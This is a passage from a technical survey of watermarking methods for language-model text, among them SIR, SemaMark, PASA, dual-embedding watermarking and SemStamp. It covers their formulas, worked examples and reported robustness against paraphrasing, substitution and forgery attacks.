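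Voting works only if the detector can match each bit it reads to its position in the message. Yoo and colleagues counted missing or extra bits in a sentence as errors. When a message continues from one sentence to the next, as in ContextLS, a missing bit also shifts the bits after it. For watermarks that write the message in blocks of tokens, *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests restarting the count at the full stop that ends each sentence, so that the shift does not carry into the next one.

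### Changes that the scores missed

The researchers measured text quality with the RoBERTa entailment score that ContextLS uses and with embedding similarity. Both were high. On film reviews, the method with grammar anchors scored 0.975 for entailment and 0.981 for similarity, against 0.985 and 0.982 for ContextLS. Keyword anchors scored lower on entailment, at 0.932. That is a reason to prefer grammar anchors, even though the keyword version recovered its candidates more often.

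These scores can stay high after changes that any reader would notice. In one review, the villains were "pretty well done and fairly well acted". The watermark changed "and" to "but", which turns the second compliment into a contrast, yet both measures gave the new sentence 0.994. Conjunctions ranked second in the order of preference because the entailment model was so insensitive to them.

Yoo and colleagues suggest moving conjunctions to the end of the list or dropping them. Dropping them raised the payload on film reviews from 0.130 to 0.151 bits per word, but also raised the error rates by one to three points. On *Dracula* the payload fell, and the error rate after light deletions rose from 3.0% to 6.2%. Dropping conjunctions also didn't solve the problem, because the method then changes other small words. For example, it changed "It is amateur hour on every level" to "of every level",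 which is ungrammatical.

Five people also rated 20 sentences from the two novels. For keeping the meaning, they gave the anchored method 3.90 out of 5, ContextLS 4.22 and the learned network 2.97. Fluency dropped by about a quarter of a point for both the anchored method and ContextLS, and by 1.32 for the network. With so few sentences, the gap between 3.90 and 4.22 is weak evidence, but it agrees with the automatic scores. The anchored method has a clear advantage with names, because it doesn't change those its recogniser finds. ContextLS turned the film series "Crime Doctor" into "Criminal Doctor".

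### When someone rewrites the whole passage

Yoo and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, which they acknowledge could change the grammatical structure their anchors rely on. They wanted attacks in which they could control the number of changed words. They also argue that someone pirating a novel would avoid paraphrasing it because readers value the original wording. That is plausible for novels, but much less so for news articles or chatbot answers, which people copy for their information.

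*Waterfall* (Lau, Niu and colleagues, 2024) compared the anchored method on news-style articles with its own watermark, which has a language model rewrite the whole article and biases the model's choice of tokens. The anchored mark had an AUC of 0.988 on unedited text and 0.567 after a chat model translated the articles into Spanish and back. After paraphrasing by various models, its AUC was between 0.363 and 0.524, which is no better than chance. At a 1% false positive rate, its detector caught 69.3% of the unedited articles and none of the paraphrased ones. *Waterfall*'s own mark kept an AUC of 0.881 when the same model paraphrased the text.

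Short messages explain much of the 69.3%, which looks odd for a method reported to make no errors on clean text. An unmarked text matches a given 5-bit message by chance once in 32 times, so even a perfect match can't meet a 1% false positive rate. Meeting that rate takes at least 7 bits, which match by chance once in 128 times. The marked articles held only 9.5 bits on average in 355 words, about a quarter of the lowest payload that Yoo and colleagues reported. Different settings or harder text probably explain the gap. Lau and colleagues also saw the detector choose different positions or candidate lists from those used in marking, even on unattacked text, which contradicts the original finding of error-free extraction.

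Like ContextLS, the published method has no secret key, so an attacker who marks the text a second time will almost always choose the same words as the owner and overwrite the message. A second mark with a random message cut the AUC to 0.664. When the attacker first read the message and then wrote its exact opposite, the AUC fell to 0.055, meaning marked articles nearly always scored lower than unmarked ones. Reliable anchors make this attack easier, because the attacker can use them to find the marked words as accurately as the owner can. One defence would be to choose among the anchors with a secret key, though the attacker could still scramble all of them.

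### Other uses of stable features

*CATER*, a 2022 scheme for recognising text from a company's model, already used the grammar around a word to decide which synonym to favour, so "region" might become "area" only beside certain parts of speech. Basing the choice on more neighbouring words makes the pattern harder for an outsider to spot, but it also gives an editor more ways to break it.

*PersonaMark* (2024) puts the mark in each sentence's grammatical structure, which it represents as a sequence of dependency labels. With about 45 labels, a sequence of five has 45⁵, or roughly 185 million, possibilities, far more than a list of synonyms offers. Replacing one noun with another doesn't change the sequence, but rewriting "The committee approved the budget" as "The budget won the committee's approval" does. This is the reverse of what Yoo and colleagues recommend, because the structure now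 has to change to carry the mark.

*A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (2025) makes more modest use of grammar. The parts of speech of the preceding words indicate how many grammatical continuations are plausible, and both the generator and the detector adapt to that number. The detector can determine the number from the text itself, without running the language model that wrote it.

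Synonym classes can also serve as a stable feature. *AutoMark* (2026), in which AI agents searched for better watermark designs, replaces each token in the secret rule with a representative of its first WordNet sense. If "approved" and "passed" shared a class, swapping them would change neither the rule for the next word nor the evidence at that position. Using synonym classes made the mark significantly more robust to substitution and slightly more robust to paraphrasing and back-translation. It also made deletions more damaging and slightly lowered the quality of the text.

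### Larger anchors

Another method gives each bit a whole sentence. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) trains two small paraphrasing models, one to write sentences that stand for 0 and the other for 1. A classifier trained alongside them reads one bit from each sentence. The detector only needs to find where sentences begin and end, and inserting or deleting words rarely changes that. Most paraphrasers also keep sentences in order. Rewriting a whole sentence gives a model far more ways to signal a bit than swapping synonyms does.

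Their system hid about 5.6 bits in 128 tokens, a lower payload than that of the anchored substitutions, and read 95.6% of bits correctly on unedited text. Paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of every method they tested, including their own. Merging two sentences would also remove an anchor and shift the later bits.

*Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023), the next scheme from the group that proposed the keyword and grammar anchors, no longer searches for particular words. It marks text while a language model writes it and spreads the tokens over all parts of the message, so a deletion weakens the evidence without shifting the positions of later bits. The detector needs no auxiliary model. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 damaged the message more than a mild DIPPER setting did, apparently because GPT-3.5 changed more of the words and the meaning.

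Such schemes must also recognise when a text contains no message. In *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026), the 2023 scheme had a false positive rate of roughly 50% at 200 tokens and over 70% at 500 in tests on web text with deletion-like edits. The newer method, which writes the message as codewords, had a much lower false positive rate and recovered the complete message from 76% of paraphrased texts. *HiMark* (2026) reports that its messages survive synonym substitution because many unchanged tokens still carry evidence. Its DIPPER test, on 32-bit messages in 300-token texts, was mild, with rewording and reordering both set to only 10 out of 100.

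## How can the meaning of the preceding text steer the next word?

Liu and colleagues replaced the hash with a sentence encoder and a small neural network, to keep a synonym from reshuffling the next green list. They trained the network to turn similar embeddings into similar green lists, and called the scheme SIR, for semantic invariant robust watermark. The language model still writes one token at a time, and the watermark still makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

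### One score for every token

SIR writes each token as follows:

1. Run the language model on the prompt and the text so far to get its usual score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Feed the text so far, without the prompt, into the encoder to get an embedding.
3. Feed the embedding into the trained network, which gives every token a watermark score close to +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the watermark scores by a strength δ and add them to the language model's own scores.
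5. Turn the totals into probabilities and draw the next token.

Tokens that get +1 are in effect green, and those that get −1 are red. With a δ of 1, a green token's score rises by 2 relative to a red token's, the same advantage as a green-list bonus of 2.

The network has four layers and returns only 1,000 numbers, so that it can work with vocabularies of different sizes. A random table, fixed in advance, assigns each token to one of those numbers. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 32 tokens share each number, so they always have the same colour as each other. The program reuses the scores for 5 to 10 tokens before computing new ones, since a few words rarely change the meaning much. If the encoder runs in parallel with the language model, generation takes almost no longer than usual. Anyone who has the encoder, the network and the table can work out the lists, so the network and the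 table have to stay secret, like the key of an ordinary green list.

### Training the network

The network has to give similar texts similar scores, and unrelated texts different ones. Liu and colleagues took embeddings of many Wikipedia passages and trained the network to reduce a similarity loss:

Lₛ = Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(T(eᵢ), T(eⱼ)) − tanh(k₁(cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) − m)) |

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two passages, T(eᵢ) and T(eⱼ) are the network's outputs for them, and m is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and k₁ is set to 20. The loss is the gap between how similar the two outputs are and how similar they should be.

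Subtracting the average matters because encoders rarely give two texts a similarity below zero. The table below shows the targets for the average of 0.45 that Liu and colleagues measured. The last column assumes scores of exactly +1 and −1.

| Similarity of the two passages | Target similarity of their scores | Tokens with a different colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.995 | under 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 12% |
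| 0.45 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.40 | −0.76 | 88% |
| 0.30 | −0.995 | over 99% |

A close paraphrase should keep nearly the whole list, while an unrelated text should get roughly the opposite list. Training can only approach these targets, because two texts that both have the opposite list to a third must have the same list, even if they are unrelated.

A normalisation loss keeps the scores balanced:

Lₙ = Σᵢ |Σₜ Tₜ(eᵢ)| + Σₜ |Σᵢ Tₜ(eᵢ)| + λ₁ Σᵢ Σₜ | R − |Tₜ(eᵢ)| |

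Tₜ(eᵢ) is the score of token t after passage i. The first part of the loss is zero when each passage's scores add up to zero, which makes about half the vocabulary green. The second is zero when each token's scores add up to zero across all passages, so that no token is green after every passage. The third pushes all the scores towards the same magnitude, R. The network trains on Lₛ + λ₂Lₙ, with λ₁ set to 10 and λ₂ to 0.1. Finally, a scaling step multiplies its outputs by 1,000 and applies tanh, which turns nearly all of them into +1 or −1.

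The scores should be equal in size because the harm to the writing depends mostly on the largest bonus that any token receives. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of spreading the scores between −1 and 1. At the same δ, all four had about the same effect on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model and a rough proxy for fluency. But those with many scores near zero needed a larger δ for the detector to work equally well.

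Plain BERT is a poor encoder for this because it gives almost every pair of texts a high similarity. The network then has to amplify tiny differences, so a small edit can change much of the list. Liu and colleagues used a version of BERT trained further to tell texts apart.

### Reading the mark

The detector runs the encoder and the network over the text again. At each position it looks up the score of the token that actually appears there, and then takes the average over all N tokens:

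s = (1/N) Σⱼ Pⱼ

In unmarked text, the positive and negative scores should cancel out and leave s near zero. In one published example, a news story about a false missile alert in Hawaii, the average score was 0.77 as generated and 0.41 after GPT-3.5 rewrote it. With scores of +1 and −1, this means about 88% of the tokens were green before the rewrite and 70% after it.

Multiplying s by √N gives the same z-score as a green list that covers half the vocabulary. For 200 tokens, an s of 0.77 gives a z-score of 10.9 and an s of 0.41 gives 5.8, both above the usual threshold of 4.

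That conversion assumes that every token is a separate piece of evidence. SIR's lists change slowly, so if "the" is green in one sentence, it is probably green in the next, and the detector counts the same evidence many times in a text that uses the word often. Liu and colleagues say that training makes the average roughly zero on unmarked text, but that they cannot guarantee this for text unlike the training material. In their tests, they avoid the problem by setting the threshold on human-written text.

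### How much an edit can change the score

Suppose an editor changes a set U of the tokens. Liu and colleagues bound the change in the average score by

|Δs| ≤ (1/N) ( Σ_{j∈U} |Pⱼ| + Σ_{j∉U} L · |E(cⱼ) − E(c′ⱼ)| )

where cⱼ is the text before token j, c′ⱼ is the same stretch after the edit, and E gives the embedding. Each changed token costs at most its own score, which is 1. Each unchanged token loses something only if the embedding of the text before it has moved. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the scores can change for each unit of movement in the embedding. If an editor changes 30% of the tokens without moving the embeddings at all, the average falls by at most 0.3, for example from 0.77 to 0.47.

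The argument has two weak points. Liu and colleagues give no value for L, and the final multiplication by 1,000 makes it very large, so a token whose raw score is close to zero can switch colour after a tiny movement. The bound also counts the new score of a changed token as zero. That is right on average for an editor who doesn't know the lists, but an editor who does can choose red tokens and do up to twice the damage.

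In the sentence "The committee approved the budget on Friday", changing "approved" to "passed" should leave the list for the next word almost unchanged, so "the" stays green. But "passed" has an even chance of being red. If a paraphraser writes "Panel members signed off the spending plan last Friday", the detector checks the new words against nearly the same lists, but about half of them will be red. SIR therefore relies on the words that a paraphraser keeps. The same is true of a fixed green list, which Liu and colleagues consider the upper limit of robustness for watermarks that add scores to tokens.

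### Tests on rewritten text

In Liu and colleagues' LLaMA-7B comparison of green lists, described earlier, SIR had the highest TPR@1% after every rewrite. The table compares it with two of those lists.

| Rewriter | SIR | Fixed green list | Green list hashed on three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0% | 59.0% | 22.5% |
| DIPPER, new wording | 76.5% | 71.5% | 22.0% |
| DIPPER, new wording and order | 87.5% | 76.5% | 15.0% |

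SIR has a large, convincing lead over the three-token hash but an unconvincing one over the fixed list. At a 10% false positive rate, the fixed list was ahead after GPT-3.5 rewriting, with 88.5% against 86.5%. It was also ahead at 1%, with 89.0% against 80.5%, when the model used beam search, which looks for a likely sequence of words instead of drawing them at random. Oddly, SIR did better when DIPPER reordered the text as well as rewording it. The rates move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests only about 200 texts per test. If so, the two highest-scoring human texts determine the 1% threshold.

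Like Unigram, SIR remains detectable when a user has the model insert a symbol after every word and then deletes the symbols. When the symbol was an asterisk, SIR's detector identified 96.9% of the texts, compared with 0.6% for a green list hashed on one token.

SIR has more trouble when marked text is mixed with text from elsewhere. The researchers placed 150 marked tokens among 600 human-written ones and measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of marked passages detected with the share of detections that are correct. When both parts were on the same topic, SIR scored 91.8 and the fixed list 92.0. When the topics differed, SIR fell to 88.1 and the fixed list only to 91.8. The human text changes the embedding that SIR uses to judge the marked passage, whereas a fixed list does not depend on the surrounding text.

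### Preferences that change with the topic

Someone can find a fixed green list by counting overused words, but SIR's lists depend on meaning, so a word might be green in an article about football and red in one about tax. In word counts taken across many topics, the two effects largely cancel out. *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* (2024) has the same two aims: token scores that change little when the meaning changes slightly, and no token that the watermark favours in every context.

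Liu and colleagues also ran their word-frequency test on SIR, with 2,000 marked texts of 200 tokens each. The guesses were about as poor for SIR as for a green list hashed on three tokens. They became slightly more accurate when all the texts shared a subject, such as species, and again when that subject was narrower, such as animals. Even then, SIR was much harder to guess than a green list hashed on two tokens.

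An attacker can therefore sort texts by topic and count words within each group. The designer can't remove this weakness without giving up some robustness, because a list that changed with every slight shift in meaning would be very hard to learn but would also change when someone paraphrased the text.

The lists may also vary less than intended. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* that SIR's preferences barely change with context on text unlike its training material, which makes them easier to infer than they appeared in the original test. That test used subjects from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and SIR's network had trained on Wikipedia text, which may explain the difference. The adaptive scheme varied its preferences more on unfamiliar text.

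### Cutting meaning into sections

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Models against Paraphrasing*, kept the ordinary random split of the vocabulary and changed only the number that determines it. They couldn't use an embedding directly as that number, because changing one entry by 0.00001 produced a green list that overlapped the old one by 24.99%. Green lists covered a quarter of the vocabulary, so this is the overlap expected by chance.

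Their scheme, SemaMark, rounds the embedding very coarsely. It takes the embeddings of the last 15 tokens from the language model itself and averages them, with the nearest token counting about 2.6 times as much as the farthest. A small network turns the average into a point on a circle. SemaMark then cuts the circle into K equal sections and uses the section number to split the vocabulary:

section = ⌊ Kφ / 2π ⌋

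Here φ is the angle of the point, and the brackets mean rounding down. With five sections, each covers 72 degrees. A text at 100 degrees and its paraphrase at 110 degrees are both in section 1, counting from 0, so they get the same green list.

If most texts fell in one section of the ring, SemaMark would behave like a fixed list. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues trained the network to place each embedding close to a slightly altered copy of itself and far from the embeddings of different texts. The resulting points spread almost evenly around the ring.

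Texts near a boundary still cause errors. For example, points at 143 and 145 degrees fall in sections 1 and 2. As a text grows, its point moves around the ring and crosses a boundary at some token, and in a paraphrase it may cross a few tokens earlier or later. The detector therefore shifts the sequence of section numbers by every distance from 15 tokens back to 15 tokens forward, computes a z-score for each shift and keeps the highest. Choosing the highest of 31 scores also raises the scores of unmarked text, so the researchers assume that a third of unmarked tokens will be green instead of a quarter.

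SemaMark's advantage over simpler schemes was small. On text from OPT-2.7B, its AUC after GPT-3.5 rewriting was 0.941, against 0.903 for a green list hashed on one token. A scheme that matches the text against a secret sequence of random numbers reached 0.939, but it reduced fluency much more than SemaMark did. After rewriting with DIPPER, SemaMark scored 0.991 and the green list 0.988. On text from the larger OPT-6.7B, the green list scored slightly higher than SemaMark after DIPPER.

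With five sections, there are also only five green lists. If the lists are independent, about 24% of the vocabulary (0.75⁵) is on none of them. Someone who counted words across all topics would find those words unusually rare, even if the texts were spread evenly across the sections. Each language model also needs its own ring, because the ring depends on that model's embeddings.

*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) applies the same rounding to single tokens. It groups the vocabulary into four clusters of related tokens. A secret key and the clusters of the last few tokens determine the random draw for the next token, so replacing a word with another from the same cluster leaves that draw unchanged. The method keeps the model's word probabilities the same on average.

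After DIPPER rewriting, the PASA detector caught between 54% and 59% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, while the detector for a green-list watermark caught between 31% and 48%. Robustness fell quickly above 500 clusters. It also fell with a longer window of preceding tokens. With half the tokens replaced, the catch rate dropped from 72.4% with a window of three to 15.1% with a window of eight. But four clusters and a window of three allow only 64 different contexts, and Ai and He warn that too short a window may make the text less coherent.

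### Giving similar words similar scores

SIR and SemaMark keep the list stable when the context changes, but a replacement word still gets a colour at random. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, tried to fix this by giving words with similar meanings similar scores. X-SIR, an extension of SIR, sorts related tokens into groups that share a score.

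Their method, Dual-Embedding Watermarking, needs no training of its own. A sentence encoder turns the last three tokens into 768 numbers. The language model's own table of word embeddings supplies 3,072 numbers for each candidate token. A secret key generates two large tables of random numbers, one for contexts and one for tokens, and multiplying by these tables produces two new lists, u for the context and v for the candidate, each with n = 3,072 entries. The multiplication hides the original embeddings but roughly preserves the distances between them. Similar contexts still get a similar u, and similar tokens still get a similar v. The candidate's bonus or penalty is

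b = δ · tanh( c √n · cos(u, v) )

Schäfer and colleagues set c to 0.5 and δ to 2 or 2.5. The factor √n is needed because two random lists of 3,072 numbers are nearly always almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically about 0.018 above or below zero, and multiplying by √n, about 55, raises its size to about 1. The table uses invented similarities for three words that might follow "The committee", with a δ of 2.

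| Candidate | cos(u, v) | Change to its score |
|---|---|---|
| approved | 0.018 | +0.92 |
| passed | 0.014 | +0.74 |
| painted | −0.036 | −1.52 |

Replacing "approved" with "passed" weakens this signal only slightly. The program computes these changes only for the 32 most likely tokens. To check a text, the detector computes the same score for every token and adds up the scores. This requires the encoder and the key, but not running the language model.

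Schäfer and colleagues generated 200-token texts with Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them. GPT-4o-mini also compared marked and unmarked versions before paraphrasing. The last column is the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the marked version minus the percentage in which it preferred the unmarked one.

| Scheme | TPR@1% | TPR at 5% false positives | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
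| Adaptive Text Watermark | 64.6% | 89.0% | −4.8 |
| SIR | 63.1% | 83.8% | −26.1 |
| Dual-Embedding, δ = 2.5 | 54.3% | 83.1% | −10.8 |
| SynthID-Text | 42.3% | 60.7% | −0.2 |
| Dual-Embedding, δ = 2 | 35.2% | 71.1% | −4.6 |
| Green list hashed on three tokens | 19.9% | 39.4% | −11.3 |

At the stricter threshold, the dual-embedding method trails SIR. With a δ of 2.5, it nearly matches SIR at the looser threshold and harms the writing much less. The ranking of the top methods also depends on which unmarked text the researchers use to set the threshold. These figures use text from the same language model. With human-written text instead, SIR moved ahead of the adaptive scheme, at 73.3% against 71.3%, and the dual-embedding method with a δ of 2.5 rose to 62.7%.

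SIR's lead over the dual-embedding method was about the same after rewriting with DIPPER, again with the threshold set on human-written text. With the DIPPER settings from the last row of the LLaMA-7B table, SIR's detector caught 76.4% of texts, while the dual-embedding method caught 66.0% with a δ of 2.5 and 46.2% with a δ of 2.

Schäfer and colleagues also tested the idea behind the method by shuffling the token embeddings so that similar words no longer had similar scores. With a δ of 2, the shuffled version had a TPR@1% of 57.0% after paraphrasing, against 35.2% for the full method. They found that the shuffled version starts with a stronger signal at the same δ but does not keep a larger share of it. Even so, the result does not support the idea that scoring similar words alike helps against paraphrasing. Scrambling the context's meaning instead cut the rate to 12.3%, so detection after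 paraphrasing depends mostly on the context. The full method had a clear advantage after translation.

Word-by-word edits gave mixed results. When BERT replaced half of the eligible words with others that fitted the context, the dual-embedding detector with a δ of 2.5 caught 92.0% of texts and SIR's caught 87.8%. Another scheme, which does not score similar words alike, had the highest rate, at 94.8%. When half the words were deleted, SIR's detector caught 90.4% and the dual-embedding detector caught 85.2%.

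Anyone can download the encoder, so the secret random tables have to protect the rule. To test that protection, Schäfer and colleagues collected 2,000 marked texts, counted which tokens tended to follow which three-token contexts, and used the counts to write forgeries. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector accepted 2.5% of the forgeries and 97.0% of genuine marked texts. They did not test an attack designed to recover the tables, which would threaten this method more directly than counting tokens.

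## How can a whole sentence carry the mark?

Steering the choice of each next word leaves the evidence in single words, which a paraphraser can replace. SemStamp, proposed by Hou and colleagues, uses the whole sentence instead. The language model writes a sentence with its ordinary probabilities, and a program computes the sentence's embedding. The program keeps the sentence if the embedding lies in a permitted region and otherwise discards it and requests another, a procedure called rejection sampling. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should leave the embedding roughly where it was, and so preserve the evidence.

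### From a sentence to three bits

To create permitted regions, SemStamp divides the embedding space into a few pieces using locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). LSH usually gives similar inputs the same result, whereas the hash behind a green list scatters them.

The method draws a few random hyperplanes through the origin. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line, in three it is a flat sheet, and in 768 dimensions it also divides the space into two halves. Each hyperplane has a normal vector n, a list of random numbers that gives the direction straight out from one side. To find out which side an embedding v is on, the program multiplies n and v entry by entry and adds the products. A positive sum gives the bit 1, and any other sum gives 0. The bits from all the hyperplanes form the sentence's signature.

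Here are the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.96, with three invented normal vectors.

| Normal vector | Sum for (3, 4) | Bit | Sum for (4, 3) | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The signatures are 100 and 110. They differ in one bit because the second line happens to run between the two points.

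### Choosing the next sentence

SemStamp uses three hyperplanes, which give eight possible signatures and so eight regions. It writes each sentence as follows:

1. Compute the signature of the previous sentence. For the first sentence, use the prompt.
2. Read the signature as a number from 0 to 7, multiply it by a large prime, and use the result to start a random draw that makes a quarter of the regions, two out of eight, valid.
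3. Have the language model write a candidate sentence.
4. Compute the candidate's signature. Keep the sentence if it is in a valid region and not too close to any hyperplane. Otherwise, return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of failures, keep the last candidate anyway.

Suppose the previous sentence is "The committee approved the budget on Friday", its signature is 010, and the draw makes regions 011 and 110 valid. The values in the table are invented. The third column gives the absolute cosine similarity between the candidate and the normal vector of the nearest hyperplane. This value must exceed 0.02.

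| Candidate | Signature | Nearest hyperplane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor called the vote a mistake. | 101 | 0.05 | Wrong region |
| Parents had protested for weeks. | 011 | 0.01 | Too close to a hyperplane |
| The money will pay for two new schools. | 110 | 0.04 | Kept |

The signature 110 then determines which regions are valid for the sentence after that.

The detector splits a text into sentences, computes their signatures and counts how many lie in a region that the preceding sentence made valid. If V of S sentences are valid and the valid share of regions is γ, the z-score has the same form as for a green list:

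z = (V − γS) / √(γ(1 − γ)S)

The detector needs the encoder and the hyperplanes but not the language model.

Hou and colleagues keep the encoder and the hyperplanes secret. They point out that someone with access to a Unigram detector can learn its whole green list by submitting each token many times over and noting the result. This attack doesn't work on SemStamp, because the valid regions change from sentence to sentence. However, with only eight possible signatures, there are only eight possible draws of the valid regions. More hyperplanes would make the rule harder to guess but the signatures less stable.

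### How often a paraphrase changes a bit

Let u be the embedding of a sentence, v the embedding of its paraphrase, and θ (theta) the angle between them. The two embeddings define a plane, and only the part of the normal vector that lies in this plane affects the two bits. The entries of the normal vector are drawn from a bell curve that favours no direction, so this part is equally likely to point anywhere around a full circle.

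The sentence gets a 1 when the normal points within 90 degrees of u, and the paraphrase gets a 1 when it points within 90 degrees of v. Those two half-circles overlap except for two wedges, each as wide as the angle θ. The bits differ only when the normal falls in a wedge. With angles in radians, a full circle is 2π, so

P(bit differs) = 2θ / 2π = θ/π

Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, took this hash from a method for rounding the solutions of optimisation problems. With d separately drawn hyperplanes, the whole signature stays the same with probability

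P(signature unchanged) = (1 − θ/π)^d

as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Narrowing*, also show. They add that these are averages over random hyperplanes. Once the hyperplanes are fixed, a tiny edit can flip a bit if the embedding happens to lie next to one.

| Cosine similarity | Angle | One bit flips | 3 bits survive | 8 bits survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% | 87% | 69% |
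| 0.95 | 18° | 10.1% | 73% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 14.4% | 63% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 20.5% | 50% | 16% |

### Twelve sentences before and after a paraphrase

Consider an opening sentence followed by 12 marked ones, with a quarter of the regions valid. Before any editing, all 12 are valid, while chance would give three:

z = (12 − 3) / √(12 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 9 / 1.5 = 6

Now someone paraphrases every sentence, including the first, and each new embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old one. Each signature has about a 63% chance of staying the same. A sentence's validity depends on both its own signature and the previous sentence's.

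| Signatures | How often | Chance of being valid | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 39.5% | 1 | 39.5% |
| The previous one changes | 37.2% | 1/4 | 9.3% |
| Only the sentence's own changes | 23.4% | 1/7 | 3.3% |

The 1/7 arises because one of the two valid regions is the one the sentence has just left, so only one of the other seven is valid. In total, about 52% of the sentences remain valid, or 6.25 out of 12, and

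z = (6.25 − 3) / 1.5 ≈ 2.2

On a bell curve, a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a z-score of 2.33, so the average paraphrased text just misses the threshold.

This example leaves out the rule about staying away from hyperplanes, treats bit flips as independent, and moves every sentence by the same angle. Without that rule, Hou and colleagues found that 72.0% of signatures survived paraphrasing with three hyperplanes, 66.6% with four, 50.8% with eight and 33.5% with 16. If 72% of signatures survive in the example, about 62% of the sentences stay valid and z is 2.9.

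Their measurements also show that the bits don't flip independently. If they did, a flip rate that leaves 72% of three-bit signatures intact would leave only 17% of 16-bit signatures intact, about half the measured share. This is probably because some paraphrases hardly move the embedding and keep all 16 bits, while others move it far and flip several at once.

### Training the encoder and avoiding the boundaries

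SemStamp has two ways to keep signatures stable. One is to train the encoder so that paraphrases have closer embeddings. Hou and colleagues started from an existing sentence encoder and used Pegasus to paraphrase 8,000 paragraphs of news. For each sentence s, they took its paraphrase t and an unrelated sentence t′, and adjusted the encoder to reduce

L = Σ max(0.8 − cos(s, t) + cos(s, t′), 0)

The loss for a sentence reaches zero once its similarity to its paraphrase exceeds its similarity to the unrelated sentence by at least 0.8. If those similarities are 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 0.2 and training continues. If they are 0.95 and 0.1, the loss is zero. This method, called contrastive learning, pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

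The other is the margin, which rejects any candidate whose embedding has a cosine similarity between −0.02 and 0.02 with any of the normal vectors. That excludes only about one degree on either side of each hyperplane, but in 768 dimensions nearly every embedding is close to any given hyperplane. A random embedding typically has a cosine similarity of about ±0.036 with the normal vector. By that estimate, about 42% of embeddings lie too close to any one hyperplane, and about 80% lie too close to at least one of three. In a follow-up paper, *k-SEMSTAMP*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that the margin rejected 80.7% of SemStamp's candidate sentences.

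In theory, the margin helps just as much. If a paraphrase moved the embedding in a random direction to a cosine similarity of 0.9, the margin would cut the chance of a bit flip from 14% to about 3%. But the margin also makes the program discard more sentences, so the language model has to write many more.

### SemStamp's original tests

Hou and colleagues tested 1,000 texts of about 200 tokens from each of three collections. Their generator was a version of OPT-1.3B trained further to write shorter sentences, which gives the detector more units to count. It also ends a candidate at a comma, so some of the "sentences" are only clauses. Pegasus, Parrot and GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the texts one sentence at a time. The low-overlap versions keep as few of the original word pairs as possible. The table gives TPR@1%.

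| Rewriter | News, green list | News, SemStamp | Reddit, green list | Reddit, SemStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 92.8% |
| Pegasus, low overlap | 42.7% | 76.7% | 67.2% | 89.0% |
| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% | 22.8% | 56.2% |
| Parrot, low overlap | 15.0% | 54.4% | 27.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5, low overlap | 5.9% | 31.3% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

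On unedited news, the green list is easier to detect than SemStamp because its detector counts about 200 tokens, while SemStamp's counts only a handful of sentences. After ordinary Pegasus paraphrasing, detection is almost equal for the two, but the low-overlap version reduces detection much less for SemStamp than for the green list.

After GPT-3.5 rewriting, SemStamp's detector missed two-thirds of the news texts. Its AUC was 0.833, against 0.828 for the green list, so SemStamp's advantage was almost entirely at the strict threshold. If paraphrases kept a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the margin worked as the theory predicts, the detector would catch nearly all of them. GPT-3.5 probably moves the embeddings much further than that. It also changed the sentences more than Pegasus did, as measured by BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using a language model's embeddings. On SemStamp's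 news texts, Pegasus paraphrases scored 72.2 against the originals and GPT-3.5 paraphrases scored 55.1.

Unigram, despite its easily discovered list, did better still. Its detector caught 92.2% of news texts after Pegasus and 82.7% after Parrot.

SemStamp hardly affected fluency. Perplexity, measured by the larger OPT-2.7B, was 10.02 for unmarked text, 10.20 for SemStamp and 12.17 for the green-list watermark. Variety in word sequences and in meaning also stayed close to that of unmarked text.

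A change of subject may barely affect perplexity, though. One prompt says that Boeing is working on a successor to Concorde, and SemStamp's continuation is about a "space elevator" that Boeing plans to build. Each sentence is fluent and follows from the last. The small base model often drifts off the subject even without a watermark, so one example does not prove that the watermark caused this. But a rule that discards sentences because of their meaning could cause such drift.

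### Clusters in place of random cuts

A random hyperplane can run straight through a group of sentences that mean nearly the same thing. k-SemStamp draws the boundaries around such groups instead. It takes many sentences from one kind of writing, such as news, computes their embeddings and applies k-means clustering:

1. Place eight centre points among the embeddings.
2. Assign each embedding to its nearest centre.
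3. Move each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres settle.

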